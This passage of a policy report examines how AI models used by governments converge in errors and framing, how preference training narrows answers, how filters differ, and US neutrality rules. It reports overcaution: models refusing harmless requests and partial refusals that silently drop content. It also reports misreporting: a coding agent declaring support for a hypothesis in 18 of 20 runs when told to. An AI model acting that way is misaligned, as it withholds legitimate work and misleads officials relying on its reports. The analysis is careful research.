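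Kim and colleagues did not establish why accurate models err more alike, but several explanations seem plausible. Weak models may scatter their wrong answers because they are close to guessing, while strong models err mainly where their training data are misleading, so two strong models trained on similar data would make the same mistakes. Some questions may also be harder for any respondent, as Jo and colleagues argue in their work on null models. Or the answer key may be wrong in places, so that two correct answers are counted as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also point to research that found similar internal representations in separately built models, which they think may explain their results.

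A second model is a weaker check on the first when the two make the same errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The overstatement was often larger when the models came from the same company.

Their simulated job market suggests that a mix of models can restore much of the variety in outcomes, even when the models' errors are correlated. Each firm had the same vacancy and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had used the same model to rank them, all would have rejected the same 75 percent. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, only about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants by lottery, 0.3 percent would have got no interview. Some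 of the 20 percent were presumably unsuitable, so the figure is not a rate of shared mistakes.

Forecasting is closer to a ministry's work than answering multiple-choice questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes by the end of 2025, and concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise." Spiro calculated each model's errors by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from its forecast, then correlated the errors between models. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data.

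That conclusion is too strong, because some of the correlation comes from how the errors are calculated. The calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts in a pair, so the two errors can't have opposite signs. Neither forecast can be too high if the question resolved yes, or too low if it resolved no.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters always say either 80 or 20 percent. Each leans the right way on 80 percent of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. On yes questions, a forecaster is too low by 0.2 after a correct lean and by 0.8 after a wrong one, so the average error is −0.32. On no questions, the forecasts are too high by the same amounts, and the average error is +0.32. The covariance of the two forecasters' errors is 0.32², or 0.102, and the variance of each is 0.16, so the errors of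 these independent forecasters have a correlation of 0.102 ÷ 0.16 = 0.64. Each forecaster's average squared error is also 0.16, almost the same as Claude's 0.161 in Spiro's test.

The gap between 0.64 and 0.77 probably reflects some excess likeness, but the example is too crude to show how much. Correlating the models' forecasts separately for the yes questions and the no questions would be a fairer test, since it would give zero in the example. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters typically fall between 0.1 and 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and does not describe the people who answered these questions.

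All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This shared bias does not depend on how Spiro calculated the correlation. The models are old, however. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and several generations have followed them. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as explanations, and leaves separating them to later research. In separate studies in the same paper, Spiro examines whether human forecasters have absorbed the models' errors.

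### Open-ended answers and the Artificial Hivemind

Writing a policy memo is an open-ended task, with no fixed list of options and no known outcome. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and put them to more than 70 models. They reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers from each model to each request. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two texts with the same numbers score 1 for similarity, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

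A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues called this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that a group of models may bring little diversity if their training overlaps.

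Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the 25 models' answers formed "just two primary clusters," one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also tried min-p, a word-selection method meant to increase variety, and found that most of the similarity remained, so they concluded that developers needed to train models differently.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated parts of the original study with 15 newer models and reanalysed answers from 43 of the original ones. The claim that answers form two clusters fails on both sets. In the original answers, 90.2 percent compared time to a river and only 3.3 percent compared it to weaving, which was not the second most common comparison. Dozens of rarer metaphors made up the rest. Time was also an unusually favourable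 topic for finding similar answers, since it was among the least varied of the 12 they tested.

This correction offers limited comfort to anyone worried about monoculture. Answers are more concentrated when nine out of ten give the same idea than when they are divided between two competing ideas. The correction does show that other ideas appear in the models' ordinary output, but an official who asks once will seldom see them.

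The objection to the similarity scores is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers on one topic will score higher than that, even if two people wrote them independently. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61.2 percent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share Schaeffer and colleagues found.

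That residual effect is the best evidence in the study that models repeat ideas beyond just staying on topic, but it does not show that they repeat more than people do, because neither team compared models with people. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but stopped because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

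The call for new training methods also went beyond the evidence. The failure of min-p is weak evidence about other remedies, particularly as a reanalysis of its inventors' own human evaluations found no gain in diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five reworded requests, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 34 percent. All five also spread the answers more widely by the embedding measures. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, many more answers became impossible to classify, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

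The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. It describes "two visually prominent regions" in a plot and presents training as part of a wider solution. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the Hivemind is real.

### Models that weigh the same documents differently

The clearest evidence that the models differ comes from a task officials might give them. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to assess 91 policies that bear on AI, most of them American. The models scored how far each policy dealt with national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Every model received the same instructions and 31-item checklist, and gave each item a score from 0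 to 100 with a justification.

According to the team's article *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), Grok reduced a policy to one dominant subject in nearly two-thirds of cases, and in more than a third it put over four-fifths of the weight on a single subject. ChatGPT and Claude recognised several goals more than twice as often as Grok. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved more like Grok, and tended to give a score of zero to subjects they treated as irrelevant.

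One of the article's examples is a Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain advanced American AI. When the researchers asked only what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all called it a national security document. Their answers differed only when the researchers supplied the detailed checklist. ChatGPT and Claude then identified cybersecurity safeguards, compliance duties and audits, while Grok still treated the rule mainly as an export control. A legislator who relied on Grok's account might not have thought to ask about the audits.

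The article says the pattern also held across 883 further documents, and treats this as a sign that the differences are systematic. But the paper's methods describe those documents as a test of the team's own reference model, so the 91 policies are the firmer basis for comparing commercial products. Carvão and colleagues also used one realistic style of prompt, and left the effect of wording for later work to test.

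Some of the difference may come from how the models use the scoring scale. A model that gives zero to a subject missing from a policy will appear to put more weight on the subjects that are present than a model that gives it 30, even if both have the same view of the policy. The reference model does not show which commercial product was right either. It measures how closely the wording of a policy matches each item on the checklist, and most of its scores fall between 40 and 65. Because it finds every subject in nearly every document, it is a doubtful standard for judging that Grok found too few. On the 20 policies that the researchers had chosen to represent safety, for example, its average score was 54.7 for national security and 53.3 for safety.

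The example of the AI rule is harder to dismiss, because the models identified different things and didn't just give different numbers of points. An agency that switched from ChatGPT to Grok might well get a different account of a bill, while switching to Claude would probably change less, even though it also comes from a different company.

Differences also appear when models design an analysis themselves. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run their own programs, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They put the question to each agent 20 times, using data that 73 human research teams had already analyzed to answer it. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a sample of 20 human teams. No agent's analysis exactly matched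 a human one, but the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human range.

To compare methods, the researchers divided the number of choices that two analyses shared by the number that appeared in either. The typical score was about 0.45 for two human analyses, about 0.45 for two by Claude Code, 0.70 for two by Codex, and 0.55 for one by Claude Code and one by Codex. On this measure, someone who already had a Codex analysis would get more variety from Claude Code than from running Codex again, and more still from a human team.

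The two agents also differed from the human teams in the same ways. Every agent plan, but no human plan, proposed comparing immigration figures from different sources. Only two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with a quarter of the human teams. These numbers are small, but the choice of countries affects whose experience a finding describes. An office comparing the two agents' reports might see many differences in method and overlook an omission they shared.

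The two agents could reach very different conclusions even when their statistics were similar. Alizadeh and colleagues told both to look for defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. For Codex the number rose from 3 to 5, so a minister who wanted a particular answer would have been much more likely to get it from Claude Code.

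### How far errors and framing come apart

None of these studies measured both shared errors and shared framing in the same set of models, so the two can be compared only loosely. The evidence of shared errors is fairly good, though it comes mainly from older models, and the size of the effect depends on the choice of null model. The evidence on framing is more mixed, and much of it concerns metaphors and checklists, which resemble a ministerial briefing only slightly.

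Models seem most alike in the first thing they mention. Most of them compare time to a river, and the three whose answers Carvão and colleagues describe all called the AI rule a national security document. They differ more in what they add when someone asks for detail. This is roughly what we would expect if common data shaped the first answer and other parts of each product influenced the rest. An official who asks three companies' models for the main cause of a problem may therefore get the same answer from all three, but asking them to work through ten possible causes could reveal real differences.

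Rewording a request may do more to vary how models frame a subject than to correct their errors. In the metaphor experiments, changing the request made the most common idea less frequent, which suggests that the models could already produce the alternatives. If every model has learned the same false statement, asking for an unusual perspective is unlikely to correct it, and an official would do better to check a source outside the models.

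Overlapping training data also cannot easily explain why Grok and Claude produced different readings of the same policies, since xAI and Anthropic presumably trained them on much of the same public text. Carvão and colleagues think that training data, later training, product design, system prompts and ordinary variation between runs all probably contributed, but their test could not separate their effects.

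## How reward functions turn a majority preference into a standard answer

Post-training may explain some of the difference between Grok's and Claude's readings of the same policies, because each company chooses its own sample answers, raters and instructions. But it can also make models more alike. After pretraining, a model can answer a question in many ways. Preference training, the part of post-training based on comparisons between answers, can make the model give one answer most of the time, even if raters only slightly prefer it. If raters at different companies share that slight preference, the companies' models may end up giving the same answer.

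### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a model how a city should reduce homelessness. Raters compare framing A, which attributes homelessness to a housing shortage, with framing B, which attributes it to untreated addiction.

To turn these choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

Pr(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

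Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards for the two answers, and exp(*r*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *r*. The developers adjust the reward function until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 55 percent of raters prefer A, the gap between the two rewards is log(55/45), or about 0.20. If 95 percent prefer A, the gap is about 2.94. So the reward function still records how close the vote was.

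That information can disappear in the next step, when the developers train the language model to earn higher rewards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, an early analysis of the problem, consider a preference of 51 to 49. If reward were all that counted, the model would do best by giving the majority's answer every time, since any other answer would lower its average score. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises

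average reward − β × average of log(*p*(*y*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*))

where *p*₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before this step, *p*(*y*) is its probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty. The second average is known as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The model that maximises the whole expression gives each answer the probability

*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) ÷ *Z*

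where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's final probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). A common shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward function, but has the same optimum.

### What happens to a 55 to 45 preference

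If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are (55/45) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model gives A 55 percent of the time, just as the raters would. With β = 0.1, the odds are (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and A's share rises to 88 percent. With β = 0.05, A's share is 98 percent. These values of β are illustrative and are not any company's actual settings. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

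The same calculation works for starting models that lean one way:

| Share of A before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

If the top and bottom rows were two companies' models, a strong penalty would keep their answers far apart, and an official who consulted both would often get two framings. With a weak penalty, both would give A nearly every time, even though they started with opposite leanings and only a narrow majority of raters preferred A. In that case, differences in training data would do little to prevent uniform answers.

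Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model matches the raters only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability. The second condition seldom held in their experiments. When they sampled two answers to a prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, one answer usually had nearly all their combined probability, possibly because longer answers are less probable.

Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure is at fault. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, since it carries the starting model's leanings into the result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as a restraint that needs careful tuning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with a weak penalty, even perfectly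 executed training would produce a narrow set of answers. Both explanations can be right. In the table, the starting model causes most of the narrowing when β is 1, and the reward causes most of it when β is 0.05.

The penalty prevents complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer with a nonzero probability before training still has one afterward. But with β = 0.05 and answers that start out equally likely, B appears only about once in 56 answers.

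### Why the preferences themselves are narrow

A 55 to 45 split produces a reward gap of 0.20 whether the raters barely care or belong to two firmly opposed camps. Raters can also choose A for unrelated reasons. Some may find its evidence stronger while others like that it is shorter, but the comparison records only the choice. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) was early to criticize such methods for fitting the average preference and treating the variation between people as noise. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent in two early studies that used trained raters. If the same 45 percent of raters are outvoted on question after question, the model may seldom give their preferred framing on any subject.

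Rating instructions can narrow the range of answers that get rewarded before raters judge any of them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) notes that preference methods are technically neutral between value systems, so the values have to come from the raters and the developers' instructions to them. Early research at both OpenAI and Anthropic used helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as criteria. Two companies could hire different raters and still get similar reward functions if their instructions are similar. It is hard to tell from outside how similar companies' instructions are today.

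Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it would narrow a model's answers even if the reward function fitted the raters perfectly. They split the reward into two parts:

*r*(*y*) = usefulness(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*)

The second part grows with the probability that a base model assigns to the answer. A positive α means that raters reward predictable text over less predictable text that is equally useful. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

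Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two framings are equally useful, and the starting model gives the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. If α were 0.5 and β were 0.1, the power would be 6, and the split would become 92 to 8. This would happen even if nobody preferred the first framing's content. Because companies pretrain on overlapping text, the same framing is probably typical for each of their models, so the bias would push them in the same direction.

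The evidence for α is good, but its interpretation is less certain. Two answers can be equally correct while one is much clearer, and clear prose may well be more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research showing that improbable text is often defective. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text in the HelpSteer test could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as the preference data grow, so collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias.

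Zhang and colleagues propose avoiding the bias by asking the model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The stated probabilities may contribute little to this increase. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for many answers and found it no better overall. On one set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2 percent with probabilities added, while a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. With or without them, a trained model can still produce many of the alternatives when asked, which fits what Schaeffer and colleagues found when they reworded requests for metaphors.

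Replacing human raters with AI judges, as many developers now do for part of the work, is unlikely to widen the range of answers that are rewarded. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reviews studies that found AI judges favour their own writing, text they can easily predict, and models related to them by training data or lineage. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. If those preferences come from pretraining, judges from different companies would largely share them, and a company that switched judges would get much the same rewards.

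### What happens to the range of answers in practice

The most detailed account of where variety disappears is a study of Olmo 3, a model family whose training data and intermediate versions are published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took 13 versions of the 7-billion-weight model and collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to contested moral questions. They measured variety by using embeddings to calculate how far apart the answers were in meaning.

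Two lines of the model went through the same three stages: training on sample answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check. The "Think" line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers that two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written. The "Instruct" line then trained further on material that included answers from several OpenAI models, and its DPO data included comparisons judged by a GPT model. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

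| Line | Sample answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

These results suggest that preference training causes only part of the loss of variety. In both lines, the largest loss came from imitating sample answers, before preference training began. DPO substantially reduced variety only in the Instruct line, which still had variety left to lose. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports an analysis by Liu that found the opposite pattern, in which training on sample answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on sample answers can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. Karouzos and colleagues' explanation, that a narrow set of teachers causes the early loss, would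 reconcile these results, but they did not test it by changing the data alone.

The imitation route may be more worrying for public bodies. A ministry that chose Olmo to avoid depending on the large companies would be using a model that had learned partly from GPT and DeepSeek how to answer.

Six other versions of Olmo went straight to reinforcement learning, without the sample answers or DPO. They kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average, even though their training had no KL penalty. The formula for the optimum predicts a severe loss of variety without a penalty, so real training can evidently stop well short of that optimum. The rewards also came largely from automatic checks, under which many different answers can score equally well, rather than from raters choosing between framings. The variety came with lower accuracy, as these versions got 50 to 61 percent of school mathematics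 problems right, compared with 93 percent for the finished Think model.

In the Think line, one of the sharpest losses was on PRISM, a collection of conversations on contested subjects, where variety fell by 78 percent. Word choice did not narrow in the same way, and on several open-ended tasks it became more varied while the meanings converged. An auditor who checked whether two briefings used the same phrases could therefore miss that they made the same points. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures show how much variety disappeared, but not whose views were lost.

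In a September 2026 study of topic salience across eight open model families, Peter and colleagues found that post-training made renewable energy much more prominent among solutions to climate change. Socio-political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less prominent. The estimated log-odds for renewable energy were 3.8 higher in the larger post-trained models than in the small base models, though part of that difference may come from model size. The researchers describe this as about 45 times more likely, but the figure applies to the odds, so a topic that appeared in 20 percent of answers would rise to about 92 percent.

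On poverty and homelessness, the odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold and the odds of mentioning worker retraining rose about 11-fold, while the odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices fell about 22-fold. Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as showing a preference for technical fixes over social and political change. Universal basic income doesn't fit that description well, so the models may have converged on well-known proposals of several kinds.

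The evidence that post-training moves model families in the same direction is fairly strong but incomplete. The statistical model lets each family start from a different level but estimates one average effect of post-training, so it does not establish that all eight families moved the same way. Peter and colleagues also tested cheaper, faster models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Compared with the open post-trained models, these mentioned alternative economic systems even less but nuclear power much more often. A topic can evidently become less common in one generation of models and more common again in another. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, stayed closest to the base models' range.

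The study also does not isolate the effect of the reward function, because its "post-training" includes sample answers and everything else a developer did after pretraining. Its prompts asked for the best solution, often in one sentence. Post-trained models follow such instructions more closely and write more concisely, which leaves less room for secondary topics. That could explain some of the losses, though it would not by itself explain why the same few topics filled the remaining room.

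### Removing bad answers and removing minority answers

A base model's variety includes errors, irrelevant remarks and abuse, so a developer who removes half of it may have helped users. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that pretrained models were better at matching the spread of people's answers but less usable, because they followed instructions poorly. An AI judge preferred finished Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, although the finished models' stories were more alike.

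*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) offers a way to separate the loss of bad answers from the loss of variety among valid ones, by counting variety only among valid answers. Suppose that out of 100 answers, a base model gives 40 bad ones, 30 valid ones with framing A and 30 valid ones with framing B. If training leaves 50 of each framing, the model has learned to avoid bad answers and kept its variety among valid ones. If training leaves 95 of A and 5 of B, the effective number of framings has fallen from 2 to about 1.2. Total variety falls in both cases, so a drop in a measure that includes bad answers could mean either one.

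Karouzos and colleagues made a similar separation on six tasks with checkable answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 83 percent of the loss of variety remained for following detailed instructions, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for one set of programming problems and under 10 percent for another. So the objection is right about some tasks and mostly wrong about others. Concentration can also strengthen an error. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

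No answer key exists for the causes of homelessness, but the raters' votes would help explain why a framing disappeared. If it lost 95 to 5, raters had rejected it, but if it lost 55 to 45, training had turned a close vote into a near-unanimous one. The formula shows that a developer can suppress answers most raters reject without also erasing views that narrowly lose. With β = 1 and an even start, an answer that 95 percent of raters reject falls to 5 percent, while framing B stays at 45 percent.

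A close vote does not prove that both answers were sound, since the 45 percent of raters who chose the losing answer may have missed a mistake in it. Reviewers would still have to check the losing framings against research on the subject. Ideally, they would disagree with one another about the policy and not know which framing won. Most companies keep their preference data private, but researchers could begin with the data for Olmo 3, which are public.

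## Safety filters, refusals and government rules on neutrality

Preference training makes some answers rarer, while a safety filter can block an answer outright or change how a model presents it. A filter's restrictions are usually chosen deliberately, and companies choose differently. Filters may therefore make companies' models less alike overall, unless a large customer sets one standard for all of them.

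### Four kinds of filter

An analyst at a federal health agency might ask a model whether other states should copy Oregon, which decriminalized possession of small amounts of drugs in 2021 and recriminalized it in 2024. Four kinds of filter could affect the resulting briefing.

Post-training can make a model tend to decline certain requests. This tendency, called a trained refusal, is built into the model's weights, so every office and contractor that uses the model inherits it. The model might discuss drug law but decline to describe how people inject drugs, which a health agency may need to know. An analyst who asks the model for a briefing will notice if it refuses the whole request. A partial refusal is easier to miss, because a briefing with no section on injection still looks finished.

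A classifier is a separate program that checks a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. If an agency used a model to summarise public comments on drug policy, a classifier built to detect drug instructions might block comments from people describing their own drug use. The summary would then omit those people's views, and an analyst reading it would have no reason to suspect this unless the tool reported what it had blocked. A block can also look like a technical fault. Some requests to Alibaba's Qwen models return an error about failed data inspection, which *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted as a refusal.

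System prompts can change an answer without blocking it. A model instructed not to take sides might describe two camps and leave out which studies were better designed. A vocabulary rule could determine whether the briefing refers to "people who use drugs" or "drug offenders". The analyst would probably have to compare the briefing with another product's to notice either effect.

Lists of preferred sources most directly affect which groups are given standing. Many office tools search for documents before the model writes, and whoever sets up the tool can limit or rank the results. If the list favours medical journals, the briefing may state their findings as facts, attribute other claims to "police groups" and omit organisations of drug users. The analyst can check the cited sources but can't tell from them which others the tool left out.

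### How much companies' filters differ

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, then tested whether they followed them. The study also sorted the stated policies into types, such as always refusing or refusing unless certain conditions hold. All four models had the same type of policy in only five categories, or 11 percent.

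| Model | Categories it claims always to refuse | Harmless but alarming-looking requests it refused | Behaviour that matched its stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 48% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 87% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 30% | 24.5% |
| o4-mini | 44% | 100% | 80.0% |

The requests in the third column matter most to an analyst with a legitimate question about drugs. Llama's stated policy was the strictest, but it refused the fewest of these requests, so a model's stated policy is a poor guide to what it will refuse. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also differed widely, although both come from OpenAI.

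The 11 percent figure needs some care. All four models matched in five categories, slightly more than the two or three expected if each had kept its own mix of rule types but assigned them to categories at random. In 13 categories o4-mini gave no usable rule, so it could not have matched the others. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models under test, also did the sorting. The refusal rates are probably firmer evidence. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two AI judges from different model families measured unnecessary refusals very similarly but differed substantially in their judgements of harmful compliance.

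Models also differ in how often they refuse foreign policy prompts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested prompts about international conflicts and found that Mistral-Small-3.2 fully refused none, while Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22.2 percent. OpenAI's larger open model refused 21.1 percent and its smaller one 0.7 percent, so an agency could change which questions its staff can get answered by switching to another model from the same company. In 18 percent of prompt pairs, Qwen3.5-122B fully refused one version but not the other. Two analysts who worded the same hypothetical differently could get different impressions of what the model will discuss.

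On ordinary social issues, refusals are much less common. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics, and ran the text through OpenAI's moderation classifier. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. Reproducing encyclopedia text is an easy request, so models might refuse requests for policy advice more often. But rates this low suggest that outright refusals explain little of the similarity in how models frame most subjects.

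The same audit found that filters change without notice. GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues note events at the time that might explain the changes, including a Texas bill on mailing abortion pills, but don't establish a cause. Staff at a public body might therefore find that a product refuses a question in September that it answered in July.

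Comparisons between countries are uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including four from American companies and four from Chinese ones. They compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But with only eight models, about a quarter of the possible ways to assign the "Chinese" and "American" labels would produce a difference at least that large (*p* = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was −0.9 points.

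Liu and colleagues' experiments within each model are more informative. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests that named Beijing and Shanghai than those that named Washington and Atlanta. They also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. An earlier paper, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), found that refusal patterns did not differ between countries, but it used older models, including Llama 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. It attributed the differences between models to developers' safety methods, since model size made no difference.

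On sensitive subjects, filters seem to make models less alike overall. If one company's model refuses an analyst's question, there is a good chance that another company's model will answer it. This variety is limited to what models will discuss, so two models that both answer the Oregon question may still frame it the same way.

### What memorandum M-26-04 requires

The American government has begun to set terms for these filters. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The White House budget office (OMB) explained how agencies must apply it in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dated December 11, 2025. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had described diversity,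 equity and inclusion as the order's main target. But the memorandum uses the word "woke" only in the order's title, and Axios thought it read like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts.

The memorandum repeats the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual and analytical questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user."

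That exception is broad. It allows the model to supply the strongest case for decriminalisation if the analyst asks for it. The memorandum does not define "readily accessible", but the phrase seems to also permit a slant that the user can easily see, perhaps because the product displays its instructions. On this reading, much of the neutrality principle is a rule against hidden judgements.

Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

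- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to reveal a system prompt or list what a classifier blocks. An agency may request those details if it thinks the planned use calls for them, along with information about bias tests, changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and filters added by a reseller. It should generally not demand a model's weights. An agency that asks only for the minimum could therefore confirm that a vendor complies on paper but learn little about its filters.

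Agencies had to include the principles in the terms of new purchases immediately, and had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

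### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the principles into a binding contract clause about two months after the deadline. Vendors must test for bias, including with pairs of matching prompts, and give advance written notice of material changes to safety policies or content moderation. If a vendor fails to correct a violation, the department may withhold payment or end the contract. The notice requirement would cover the kind of unannounced change that Dai and colleagues detected, if the vendor considered it material.

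The clause is stricter than the order in two respects. The order forbids developers from intentionally building in ideological judgements, while the clause forbids default answers that promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the cause. The order also makes an exception for judgements that users request or can easily see, but the clause allows only a perspective that the user explicitly requests.

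It covers less than its wording suggests. It excludes the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories. The department also gives Microsoft Office as an example of a common product that may be exempt, which leaves some doubt about whether an AI assistant inside Word is covered.

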